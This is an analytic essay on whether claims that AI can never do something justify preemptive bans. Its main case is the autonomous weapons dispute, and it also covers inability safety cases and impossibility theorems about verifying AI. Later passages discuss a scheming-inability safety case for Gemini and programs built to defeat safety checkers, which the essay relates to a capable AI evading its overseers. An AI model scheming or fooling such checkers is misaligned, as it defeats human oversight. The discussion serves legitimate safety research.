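# Whether Claims That AI Can Never Do Something Justify Banning It in Advance

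## The argument from "AI can never" to a ban

A preemptive ban is a law that prohibits a technology before it is in general use. In *The Need for a Preemptive Prohibition on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, Stephen Goose (2014), arms director of the advocacy group Human Rights Watch, gave as the best example a 1995 protocol against blinding lasers, which states agreed to when the United States and China had only prototypes. Campaigners have asked for such bans on several applications of artificial intelligence. Some of them base the request on a categorical claim, a statement that AI will never be able to do something, with no date, condition or probability attached. One such claim is that no machine will ever reliably judge whom soldiers may lawfully attack. Others concern reading emotions from faces or keeping a very capable system under human control. A machine's inability to do a task is not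 in itself a reason to prohibit the machine, so the case for a ban depends on further steps, and a reader may accept some of these and reject others.

The argument became prominent through a dispute over autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. The Patriot anti-missile system is a limited example. A human operator switches it on and can override it, but the system can pick out an incoming missile and fire. Campaigners usually use "fully autonomous weapons" to mean future machines that would work without meaningful human control, which is why Goose could write in 2014 that none yet existed.

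### The dispute of 2012 and 2013

On 19 November 2012 Human Rights Watch (2012) called on governments to ban fully autonomous weapons pre-emptively. *Losing Humanity*, a report it produced with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, gave the initial evaluation that such weapons "would appear to be incapable" of obeying key principles of the laws of war. The two groups wanted a treaty banning the development, production and use of the weapons.

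Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. For example, a soldier must not mistake a farmer with a spade for a rifleman. Proportionality requires that expected civilian harm not be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. A commander violates this rule by destroying an occupied apartment block to kill one sentry on the roof.

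Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016), a point-by-point answer to critics, gives the fullest argument that machines would fail at both distinction and proportionality. It argues that better sensors will not solve distinction, because fighters often hide who they are and the attacker has to read their intentions from tone of voice, facial expression or posture, which people can do because they identify with other people. It considers proportionality harder still, because the legal test is whether a "reasonable military commander" would have launched the attack, and no programmer could foresee every situation in which a weapon might have to apply that test.

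In 2013 the American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman replied in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* that research into machine decision-making was only a couple of decades old and that "no basis exists for such sweeping conclusions about the future of technology". They objected to the certainty of these conclusions, but thought it "quite possible" that autonomous weapons would never meet the standard. They described engineers as a long way from a machine that could judge proportionality among civilians. They also sketched how a machine might come to make such judgments, for instance by learning from examples of human decisions, and pointed out that human judgments of this kind are matters of probability too.

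The word "never" is partly the critics' paraphrase. Anderson and Waxman used it to summarise the campaigners' view for general readers in The New Republic's *Don't Ban Armed Robots in the U.S.* Goose called compliance "highly unlikely" and granted that nobody had proof either way. But Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) does make the categorical claim that, given their technical limits, machines "would never be able to approximate or surpass" people at some kinds of task. Its *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says only that the weapons "would struggle to" tell civilians from combatants.

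In November 2026, a review conference in Geneva failed to open negotiations on an autonomous weapons treaty and agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" (Løvold, 2026). Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* and Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) both attribute the outcome to American and Russian opposition.

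### The premises

Human Rights Watch had several grounds for a ban and did not set them out as a formal argument. The part that starts from what machines cannot do comes to this:

1. AI will never do the task to the required standard.
2. People would deploy it anyway.
3. The harm would be grave.
4. No lesser measure would prevent that harm.

Therefore governments should ban the technology now, its development included.

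Anderson and Waxman called the first premise "mostly empirical", and that seems right because it is a forecast about engineering, although the standard comes from law and so from human choice. The word "never" makes the ban permanent. If the premise said "not yet", the same reasoning would support a moratorium, a prohibition that ends on a date or when stated conditions are met. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, urged states in 2013 to adopt national moratoria until international discussions could take place. "Never" also removes an objection to the ban. Anderson and Waxman feared that a prohibition would prevent the use of weapons safer for civilians than human soldiers. If no such weapon is possible, a ban gives up none of that benefit.

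Premise 2 is a forecast about governments and armies. The argument needs it because a weapon that cannot recognise a farmer is no danger to farmers while it stays in a warehouse. Human Rights Watch drew its evidence for the premise from cluster munitions. Armies used them widely in populated areas, in Iraq in 2003 and in Lebanon in 2006, although their defenders used to say that an army could lawfully drop them on a lone military target in an empty desert.

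A weapon can fail the legal standard and still win fights, so someone might still buy it. Anderson and Waxman themselves expected that someone would before long build and sell a robot that shoots at whoever is shooting but cannot take nearby civilians into account. They wrote that such systems are much easier to make than lawful ones. The two camps therefore come close to agreeing on premise 2 but disagree about the remedy, because Anderson and Waxman thought the states most likely to field such machines would be the least likely to respect a treaty. More recently, the AI company Anthropic declined to let the US Department of Defense use its products for fully autonomous weapons, and the department rejected that limit in February 2026, according to Human Rights Watch. For premise 2, this is evidence that a leading military wants to keep the option open, which is weaker than evidence that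 it would field a weapon it knew to be unlawful.

Premise 3 mixes facts and values. How many civilians would die is an empirical question. So is the risk Human Rights Watch raised, that one malfunction in a swarm of weapons could set off a large attack and a reply in kind. Whether the harm counts as grave also depends on what it is compared with. Human soldiers misjudge targets out of fear, panic or vengeance, and Anderson and Waxman argued that machines might in some settings make fewer such mistakes or use less force. Human Rights Watch answered that soldiers also feel compassion and a strong reluctance to kill, which machines would lack. Neither point settles whether machines would do more harm than soldiers. A machine could fall short of what the law demands and still kill fewer civilians than the troops it replaced. Then premise 1 would be true and premise 3 doubtful. Someone who holds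 that any unlawful killing by a machine is intolerable, whatever soldiers would have done, is making a moral judgment and should defend it as one.

### The lesser measures

Premise 4 compares a ban on everything, including development, with whatever milder policies are available. The mildest is wait-and-see, which postpones restrictions until people can observe the technology or its harms. For example, a government might write no rules for armed robots until one appears on a battlefield. Neither side in the weapons dispute defends this policy. Goose called it irresponsible. Anderson and Waxman called it shortsighted because designs become hard to change once engineers have settled on them. They wanted legal standards to guide research from the start, and instead of a ban they proposed national rules and shared practices that would develop along with the weapons.

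A use ban goes further. It prohibits deploying a technology, either entirely or in named settings, but leaves research and testing lawful. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, took this kind of position in 2020 when it stated that police must never use fully autonomous weapons against people at an assembly, as Human Rights Watch noted. In war, a narrower restriction might be enough. Anderson and Waxman suggested programming early weapons with hard rules, such as not firing if any human is within a set distance of the target. A weapon under that rule would not have to weigh civilian lives against military gain, though it would still have to detect people reliably. They also considered undersea combat between machines, where few civilians are present. These cases also weaken premise 1, because they show that "the task"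 is several tasks of very different difficulty. Human Rights Watch replied with a form of premise 2, arguing that armies would not keep to the easy cases once they owned the weapons.

States party to a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also carry out a legal review before they adopt a new weapon. There is little evidence that these reviews work or that they fail. Human Rights Watch counted fewer than 30 states with a known review process in 2016, and knew of no state that had stopped developing or producing a weapon because the weapon failed a review. Anderson and Waxman reported from their own interviews that Pentagon lawyers had rejected several proposed weapons, including blinding lasers. States rarely publish such decisions, so both statements may be accurate. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether reviews work, which is a reason not to rely on them alone.

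A development ban prohibits research, design or production directed at a technology. Human Rights Watch proposed one that would outlaw research on technology that has no use except in fully autonomous weapons, or that its makers explicitly intend for them. Laboratories could still work on self-driving cars. The proposed ban covers research because states seldom give up a weapon after they have paid for it, especially when rivals have it too. A preemptive ban does not have to cover development. The 1995 laser protocol, for example, covers only use and transfer.

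Anderson and Waxman objected most strongly to this part of the proposal. If states outlaw the research, they wrote, later generations will not even know what benefits they lost. A development ban would also make a mistaken "never" in premise 1 hard to correct, because it would stop much of the testing that ordinarily shows whether a machine can do something. Human Rights Watch could answer that civilian research would continue and reveal a good deal about machine perception and judgment, though presumably less about targeting.

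None of the four premises is a moral principle, so they cannot by themselves support a conclusion about what governments should do. The argument also needs a moral premise, roughly that governments ought to prevent grave harm even if that means giving up possible benefits. How certain the harm must be is a separate question, and campaigners answer it by appealing to the precautionary principle, which holds that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. Many opponents of autonomous weapons also hold that it is wrong to leave a decision to kill to a machine, however well the machine decides. That objection would apply even if premise 1 were false.

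### The opposite conclusion from the same premise

If machines will never tell civilians from combatants, any army that sends one to fight among civilians breaks existing law, and the lawyers who review new weapons ought to reject it. Anderson and Waxman noticed this implication in the 2012 report, since weapons "incapable" of obeying the laws of war would seem to be illegal without any new treaty. Some critics of the ban concluded that it would add nothing, because a weapon unable to comply would fail its review and nobody would go on to develop or use it. According to The New Republic, the British government also considered existing law strong enough, although that view does not depend on believing that machines will always fail.

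Human Rights Watch replied that the existing laws of war deal mainly with the use of weapons, whereas a treaty could stop the development and production of autonomous weapons before an arms race began. Many states carry out no legal reviews of new weapons. A clear prohibition would also stigmatize autonomous weapons, which might restrain even governments outside the treaty.

All of this concerns how states behave, not what machines can do. Someone who is certain that AI will never judge a target lawfully, but who trusts armies not to use such weapons, has no reason here to want a ban. There is a reason to want at least a moratorium if one expects machines to manage it in thirty years and armies to deploy them in ten.

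## Restating the claim so that it can be tested

The argument's first premise, that AI will never do the task to the required standard, is too vague to test because it doesn't specify the task, how well a machine would have to do it or which machines count. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) offers a method for dealing with such statements. It treats as a prediction any statement about future AI that evidence could show to be false. It introduces the idea by quoting a Boeing engineer who declared that nobody would ever build a bigger plane than the 247, which held ten people. That claim was clear enough for anyone to see that it was wrong.

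Armstrong and colleagues first extract the most reasonable falsifiable prediction they can from an argument. They then look for unstated assumptions that the argument depends on, because the two sides often disagree about those rather than the stated conclusion. They warn against cheating during extraction, as when a critic exaggerates a claim until it is absurd or a defender weakens it until it is safe from refutation. They do not consider it a fatal problem if the person who made the argument disowns the extracted version. That version is usually weaker than the original claim and more likely to be true, but it may justify only a weaker measure than a ban.

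### Five details to fill in

To be testable, the claim that "machines cannot judge proportionality" has to specify the task, the standard of success, what the machines are compared with, the class of systems and the time span.

The task has three parts: estimating how many civilians an attack would harm, estimating what the attack would gain, and weighing one against the other. Human Rights Watch quotes a critic of the ban who had no doubt that engineers could program a machine to make the first estimate, but thought a machine was unlikely to manage the second in the near future. Human Rights Watch doubts both and expects the weighing to fail even if a machine could put numbers on each side. Some critics judge proportionality when the commander decides to send the weapon out. Human Rights Watch replies that proportionality depends on conditions at the moment of the strike, so the machine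 itself would have to deal with unforeseen changes.

The standard is harder to define, since the "reasonable military commander" test allows a fairly broad margin of judgment. A tester could still present the same 300 attacks, real or invented, to a machine and to a panel of experienced officers and military lawyers, and count a decision as acceptable if most of the panel would accept it. Anyone who objects that a panel's approval does not make an attack lawful would need to propose another standard or accept that the claim is not about performance.

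A machine that misjudges one attack in twenty falls short of perfection, but it does better than human commanders if they misjudge one in ten. The British mathematician Alan Turing made a similar point in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), in response to mathematical proofs that any given machine must fail on some questions. He wrote that nobody had proved the human intellect was free of such limits. He added that people give wrong answers too often themselves to be justified in being very pleased when a machine does.

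Claims about what AI can never do often make an unstated assumption about the class of systems they cover. Human Rights Watch's argument that no programmer could foresee every situation assumes that engineers write the software's rules by hand. Many current AI systems learn from examples instead and can respond to situations that no engineer listed, though not necessarily well, so the argument as it stands does not apply to them. A defender could extend it by adding another reason, such as that wars differ too much for past examples to be a reliable guide.

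Turing's 1950 prediction about the imitation game shows how to state a time span. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about a billion digits would play so well that the average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. Anyone could check this in 2000. A negative claim can take the same form, such as the claim that no weapon in service before 2040 will match experienced commanders on the panel test.

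### Seven meanings of "cannot"

This procedure works if the claim concerns what machines will be able to do. But people also use "cannot" in other senses, and evidence that refutes the claim in one sense may be irrelevant to it in another.

| Meaning of "cannot" | "Machines cannot judge proportionality" then means | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| A proof rules it out | No algorithm can solve this problem | An error in the proof, or a difference between the problem in the theorem and the one a commander faces |
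| Physics rules it out | The judgment would break a law of nature | A single working example |
| The definition excludes it | Only a moral agent can "judge", and a machine is not one | No performance by a machine, only an argument for another definition |
| There is nothing to detect | No attack is really proportionate or disproportionate | Good reason to think that some verdicts are correct |
| Engineers will never manage it | No future machine will meet the standard | One machine that meets it |
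| Engineers have not managed it yet | No existing machine meets the standard | One existing machine that meets it |
| Machines ought not to do it | It is wrong to leave this judgment to a machine, however able | A moral argument, not a test result |

In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas used a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel to argue that AI is impossible. In any formal system that contains arithmetic, one can build a sentence G that is equivalent to "there is no proof of G in this system". If the system is consistent, it contains no proof of G, so G is true. Lucas held that a machine could never recognise that its own version of G is true, whereas people supposedly can recognise that theirs is. Armstrong and colleagues point out that this puts no limit on how well a machine might perform, so it is unclear how anyone could test it. They extract the weaker prediction that self-reference will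 be a problem for advanced AI.

They also find that Lucas's argument tacitly assumes that a real program on a real computer resembles an ideal reasoner that instantly proves everything its axioms allow. Neither computers nor people are like that, and people can contradict themselves and still reason. A reader can therefore accept Gödel's theorem and still reject Lucas's conclusion.

The "no free lunch" results also leave room for AI, although they can seem to rule it out. Bruce Edmonds used them to show that there is no universal intelligence, meaning one that outperforms all others in every circumstance. But those circumstances include countless ones that no person will ever meet. Armstrong and colleagues note that an algorithm could still do better than any human in every situation a human would ever encounter. A machine that judges proportionality for an army, for example, would not need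 to judge it well in every conceivable world.

The law of conservation of energy implies that every perpetual motion machine will fail, including those nobody has designed yet. Armstrong and colleagues count this as a prediction. A claim with no date can therefore be respectable if a well-tested law supports it. No known law of this kind rules out a machine that can judge proportionality, and human brains, which are also physical objects, already do so to some degree.

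Human Rights Watch argues that a full moral agent has consciousness, intentionality and free will, which a machine running algorithms lacks. If judging requires these qualities, a machine could agree with the best commanders on every attack without having judged any of them. The claim that machines cannot judge then rests on a definition, so progress in engineering cannot refute it. For the same reason, it is not evidence of how many civilians a machine would kill, and a campaigner who relies on it needs separate evidence that the harm would be grave.

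It is useful to ask anyone who claims that a machine can never do something whether any performance would change their mind. If not, they are making a point about definitions or morality. Turing suspected that many claims about what machines can never do were of this kind. When someone described a method by which a machine might do the task, he wrote, critics tended to find the method "really rather base", whatever it achieved.

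The objection that there is nothing to detect matters most for emotion recognition and crime prediction. If it held for proportionality, it would also count against human commanders, since they could not get the answer right either.

Turing gave the classic account of how people confuse what machines cannot do yet with what they will never do. Under the heading "Arguments from Various Disabilities", he discussed critics who grant that machines can do many things but insist that no one will ever make one do certain others, such as be kind, learn from experience, use words properly or tell right from wrong. The critics usually offered no support. Turing thought they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for anything slightly different. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that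 it is silly to learn French.

He argued that many of those limits came from the very small storage capacity of most machines. Until shortly before he wrote, a capacity of even a thousand digits had been rare. The critics had mistaken a fact about existing machines for a property of all machines.

A forecast that machines will never do X needs a reason to expect the obstacle to last. Their failure so far is not enough by itself, though rejecting that argument does not show that they will one day succeed. Past failure can still be evidence, especially if a limit persists after engineers have removed its supposed cause. For example, if targeting systems kept making the same mistakes despite far more data and computing power, the forecast that they always will make them would become more credible.

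Ada Lovelace wrote in 1842 that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer, had "no pretensions to originate anything". In 1949 the physicist Douglas Hartree limited the claim to existing machines, which he said did not seem able to think for themselves, and left open whether a later machine could. Turing endorsed this more careful version.

### Weizenbaum's "ought not"

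Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, granted in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments. "The point is that they ought not be given such tasks", he wrote. He thought computers might even reach correct decisions in some cases, but always on a basis that no human being should accept. *Judging Computation* (Berry 2024) quotes the passage at length, and *The Limits of Computation* (Berry 2023) describes his position as a normative limit on computing. Applied to weapons, this limit means that a machine should not decide whether an attack is proportionate, even if it decides as well as the best commander.

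An objection of this kind still holds after any technical success, provided it does not tacitly depend on computers being unable to do the task. Weizenbaum's objection partly does. In the same passage, he gives as one reason that nobody yet knows how to make computers wise, and concludes that they should not be given tasks demanding wisdom "now". The word "now" means that his conclusion supports a moratorium, to be lifted if somebody finds a way to make them wise.

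In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, the Stanford computer scientist Bruce Buchanan (1976) found that the book's moral claim rests on a categorical one. In his summary, the book argues that it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons, and that computers can never fully understand human problems because they must ignore experience that language cannot describe. It concludes that it is wrong to make computers handle human affairs that call for understanding and empathy. If this is the argument, the conclusion no longer follows once a machine achieves full understanding, or once someone shows that the task does not require it.

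Weizenbaum's emphasis was different when he answered another reviewer, the AI pioneer John McCarthy. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), he denied having set any limit on the intelligence a computer could attain and pointed out that his book rejects impossibility arguments that rest entirely on present ignorance. He did maintain that a computer's intelligence must always be alien to ours in some human affairs, because a computer does not learn about the world as a person does. This claim is still categorical, but it concerns how a machine understands things rather than how well it performs.

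Weizenbaum objected to psychotherapy by computer because he thought it would lead patients to regard themselves as mere objects. He compared this with surgeons who, after years of seeing patients as things to cut and sew, come to see everyone that way. By Weizenbaum's account, McCarthy saw no objection if the treatment cured people. Part of this dispute can be tested, since researchers could study how patients who use such programs come to see themselves. Whether a cure would justify that harm is a moral question.

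### Shifts within one text

Human Rights Watch's 2016 case for a ban switches between several of these meanings within a few pages. It says that autonomous weapons "would likely be unable to comply reliably" with the laws of war, and that telling lawful from unlawful targets poses "great, if not insurmountable" difficulties. It then says that people can understand unforeseen behaviour in ways that machines "simply cannot", but soon afterwards calls it only "highly unlikely" that technology could ever replicate the necessary human qualities. The chapter's moral section adds that no technical improvement can solve the problem of leaving a life-and-death decision to a machine.

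An organisation may have several reasons for wanting a ban, and these statements do not contradict one another, but they support different conclusions. Only "simply cannot" removes Anderson and Waxman's worry that a ban would give up weapons safer for civilians than soldiers are. If compliance is just "highly unlikely", the ban's supporters have to explain why the remaining chance of such weapons is worth giving up. They may have a good explanation, for instance that nobody should risk civilians' lives on a small chance of success. But they should not defend "highly unlikely" when critics object and then argue as if they had established "simply cannot".

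Turing described another shift, which he called the "heads in the sand" objection. It holds that the consequences of thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that machines cannot think. Dread of a weapon may justify prohibiting it, but it is not evidence about what the weapon will be able to do.

### Inability claims in safety cases

AI developers also make claims about what AI cannot do, for the opposite purpose. They argue that a system is safe to release because it is too weak to do serious harm. Such an argument can form part of a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out its usual steps:

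1. A team of testers lists ways in which the system could cause a catastrophe if nothing restrained it.
2. The team designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out the real plans.
3. The developer tries to make the system succeed, including by training it further on human demonstrations, and it still fails.
4. The developer argues that the system will go on failing throughout a stated deployment period. Extending that period requires a new assessment.

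In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) work this out for cyberattacks. One danger they consider is that a system might let a technical non-expert attack critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which participants try to find and exploit weaknesses in practice systems. The developer has to show that a non-expert with the system's help does not reach the apprentice's level, and explain why the exercises resemble real attacks. The template also lists "defeaters", reasons why a claim might fail despite the evidence, and calls for a revision if new kinds of attack appear. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar argument built on capability "red lines", but cautions that such a case might not be sufficient even for near-term systems.

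Even a claim this narrow is hard to establish. One success on a proxy task is evidence that a system has an ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers used poor prompts or that the system hid its ability. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend a margin of safety, which a developer can establish by showing that the system also fails much easier versions of the task. They expect inability arguments to work badly for very capable systems, because an AI that could automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some dangerous abilities.

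In 2025, Google DeepMind published a case that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. According to the case, a scheming AI would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and an awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and Gemini lacked at least one of these. Six outside reviewers examined the case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They praised its clear structure but found that it did not define "severe harm" or specify whether "the model" included added tools and memory. It also did not specify whether "internal deployment" meant deployment to a few teams or to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

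The reviewers also found that the argument itself contains a poorly supported "cannot", the claim that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. They offered two counterexamples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. The reviewers' own threshold for severe harm was $1 billion, or at least a hundred deaths or thousands of casualties. On the figures they give, only CrowdStrike clearly meets it, so whether Knight Capital counts as a counterexample depends on how severe harm is defined.

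They also worried about how long the case would stay valid, because some of the abilities that would undermine it also make an AI product more useful, and developers are working to improve them. They wanted the case to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

A testable claim about proportionality would be about one targeting system's results on a set of test attacks, and it would apply only until the system's makers changed the software. Such a claim could justify keeping that system out of service for now, but not permanently banning every system that might come after it.

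## Checking a claim that rests on a proof

An impossibility theorem is a mathematical proof that no method can solve a problem as the theorem defines it. It is the strongest support a categorical claim can have, because it covers methods that nobody has invented yet. For example, nobody needs to test new ways of writing the square root of 2 as a fraction, since the ancient Greeks proved that there is none. But the certainty extends only to the problem in the theorem, whereas a ban applies to real machines. Anyone who meets such a proof in an argument for a ban should ask:

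- Do the theorem's assumptions hold for the machines that the ban would cover?
- Must every method fail on typical cases, or only on at least one case?
- Does the theorem exclude good approximations, or only perfect success?
- Does it apply to people as well? If so, it gives no reason to prefer a person to a machine.

### Five kinds of impossibility

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) sorts the theorems relevant to AI into five categories by the source of the difficulty.

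Some theorems about deduction set limits on what anyone can prove or compute with certainty. The standard example is Turing's result that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop.

Indistinguishability theorems apply when different causes produce the same observations, so no amount of data can separate them. For instance, an AI cannot work out what people want from their behaviour alone, because somebody who keeps losing at chess may be trying to win but playing badly, or may be losing on purpose.

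Induction theorems concern generalising from limited experience. They include the no-free-lunch results, which Edmonds used against the idea of a universal intelligence. These results imply that one learning method can beat another only on problems whose structure suits it.

Tradeoff theorems show that several desirable properties cannot all hold at once. For example, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' rankings into one ranking for society has all of a short list of desirable properties.

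Intractability theorems are about problems that can be solved in principle but take too much time, memory or data. For example, to compute some functions, a neural network with few layers would have to be exponentially larger than a deep one.

Brcic and Yampolskiy warn that some theorems are too specific to apply widely or have implicit assumptions that limit their use. They left out many theorems about machine learning as too narrow. They also list several well-known "impossibilities" as unproven, including the claim that an AI can never explain its decisions both accurately and comprehensibly. That claim depends on treating an explanation as a mathematical proof, which is rarely what people want when they ask a bank why it refused them a loan.

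### No checker works for every program

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues used a deduction theorem to argue that it is impossible in principle to contain a superintelligence, an AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Their argument starts from the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop on a given input.

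Suppose a program H could always correctly determine whether a given program stops on a given input. An engineer could then write a program G that takes the code of any program and uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own code as input. G runs forever if H's answer is "it stops", and stops if H's answer is "it runs forever". When G is given its own code, H's answer about G is wrong in either case, so H cannot exist.

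The next step is a reduction, which shows that solving a new problem would also solve one already known to be unsolvable. Suppose a checker C could read any program and its input and always determine correctly whether running the program on that input would ever cause a specified harm, such as deleting a hospital's records.

1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program W that first runs T on I in isolation, so that nothing T does affects the outside world. If T stops, W then deletes the records.
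3. W deletes the records if T stops on I, and otherwise never does.
4. Apply C to W. Its answer also settles whether T stops on I.
5. C would therefore solve the halting problem for every program and input. Since that is impossible, C cannot exist.

The same reasoning works for any harm that a program could carry out by a definite command. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) points out that anyone who runs a harmful program for long enough will see the harm, but no amount of watching proves that a program will stay harmless. He describes a short program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Whether this program is harmless depends on Goldbach's conjecture, which has been neither proved nor disproved. There is no counterexample below 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, so even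 a very long test would reveal no harm.

Alfonseca and colleagues then move from all programs to one kind, a superintelligence that they assume could simulate any other program and would take the state of the world as its input. They conclude that nobody can compute whether to let it run. This does not follow, because the theorem rules out only a single checker that is right about every program. It leaves open whether someone could prove a particular program harmless. A program that can simulate every other program may still contain no command that reaches the hospital's records, and then the proof that it is harmless is short. A superintelligence that acts in the world would be far harder to analyse, but the halting problem does not show that the analysis is impossible. Even Roman Yampolskiy, who argues that advanced AI is uncontrollable, notes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the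 proof holds "only for arbitrary programs".

The theorem also applies to ordinary software. Alfonseca and colleagues observe that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of safety. If the lack of a universal checker justified banning superintelligence, it would justify banning spreadsheets too. The relevant difference is how much harm a failure could do, and the theorem has no bearing on that.

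Yampolskiy's own proof that AI is uncontrollable has a similar problem. It uses self-defeating orders such as "Disobey!", which a machine can neither consistently obey nor consistently disobey. Brcic and Yampolskiy acknowledge that this proof covers only explicit control, in which the machine takes each order literally, and that it applies equally to people and even to self-control. An officer cannot make a soldier obey "Disobey!" either, but armies still control soldiers well enough for most purposes.

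### Programs that engineers can prove harmless

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept that no one can verify an arbitrary AI but argue that engineers can build AI that is verifiable from the start. The engineers would begin with components that provably have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. They could build infinitely many different systems this way, all guaranteed to have the property.

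The halting problem does not arise for many neural networks. An ordinary feed-forward network performs a fixed number of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications, so it always stops. If its input is 8 bits long, an engineer can test all 256 possible inputs. Testing every input quickly becomes infeasible as inputs get longer, because a 300-bit input has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe.

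Melo and colleagues therefore suggest filtering outputs with a second program, which they call a judge. The judge examines each output before release, and the system replaces any output it rejects with one known to be acceptable. It is easy to prove that such a system never releases a rejected output, but writing the judge is hard. A judge could enforce the minimum-distance rule that Anderson and Waxman suggested for early weapons, although the proof would cover only the software, not the sensors. Nobody knows how to write a comparable judge for proportionality.

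Some software already works on this principle. Pérez-Acle gives the example of eBPF, which adds small programs to the core of an operating system and admits only those it can prove safe. It rejects some harmless programs because it cannot prove them safe. To measure this effect in a simple setting, he examined every possible machine of a certain type with three, four or five internal states. A crude rule that admitted only machines with no forbidden operation admitted no harmful ones. But the share of harmless machines it admitted fell from 71.9 per cent at three states to 47.3 per cent at five. A guarantee may therefore be available only for less useful systems, which gives developers a commercial reason to do without it.

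By the theorem, a checker must fail somewhere, and Pérez-Acle also tested how often this happens on typical programs. He generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Among the longest programs, running each for eight steps missed 30.2 per cent of the unsafe ones, while running each for 128 steps missed none. He then wrote programs to defeat particular checkers. Each program runs the checker on its own code and performs the forbidden action only if the checker passes it. Every checker that used less than the full time limit was wrong about the program written against it.

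Which of these results matters more depends on who writes the programs. The random programs are the better guide to accidental mistakes, though real software is hardly random. The worst case is more relevant if the danger is a capable AI that tries to get past its overseers. Pérez-Acle's simulations do not show how often real AI systems would try this.

The halting problem assumes unlimited memory, but real computers have a limited amount. On a machine with m bits of memory, it is possible to compute whether a program will halt, because after at most 2<sup>m</sup> steps the machine must either have stopped or begun to repeat itself. But Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right would need roughly that many steps on some programs, so correcting the assumption does not give anyone a usable universal checker.

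*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) applies the halting problem to weapons, but acknowledges that an algorithm can still solve it for some inputs. An army buying a weapon needs to assess that weapon's software, not all possible software. The theorem limits how well anyone can predict what programs will do, which is a different task from telling a farmer from a rifleman, so it doesn't support the claim that machines will never be able to tell them apart.

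### Is human-like cognition too hard to learn?

Undecidability does not show that machines will fall short of people. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) tries to prove something closer to that, with an intractability theorem about learning from human data. If the proof were correct, it would support many claims about what AI that learns this way can never do.

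The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D of how people behave in different situations. The examples contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including one that nobody has invented yet. She must find a program no larger than a given size K that behaves in a human-like way.

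The required standard is very low. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours and B<sub>s</sub> the set of behaviours that people might show in situation s. Choosing at random succeeds with probability |B<sub>s</sub>|/|B|. Dr. Ingenia's program A only has to satisfy

Pr[A(s) ∈ B<sub>s</sub>] ≥ |B<sub>s</sub>|/|B| + ε(n),

where n is the length of the description of a situation. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. She does not even have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of finding such a program is not negligible in the same sense.

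The proof is again a reduction, this time from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives sample pairs (x, y), where x is a string of bits and y is a single bit. It is promised that either some short, fast program predicts y from x perfectly or no program of that size does noticeably better than guessing, and it must determine which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable, meaning that, under standard assumptions, no method can solve it in a time that grows only as a power of the input's size.

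Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method M. Someone could feed M the samples from a Perfect-vs-Chance problem and test the resulting program on fresh samples. If the program did noticeably better than guessing, the first case would hold, and if repeated attempts all failed, the second almost certainly would. M would thus solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since that is impossible, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that M cannot exist.

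They infer that any AI built in the next few decades or so is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, and that its errors "cannot be contained to be small". They think some systems look human-like only because people have not tested them rigorously enough.

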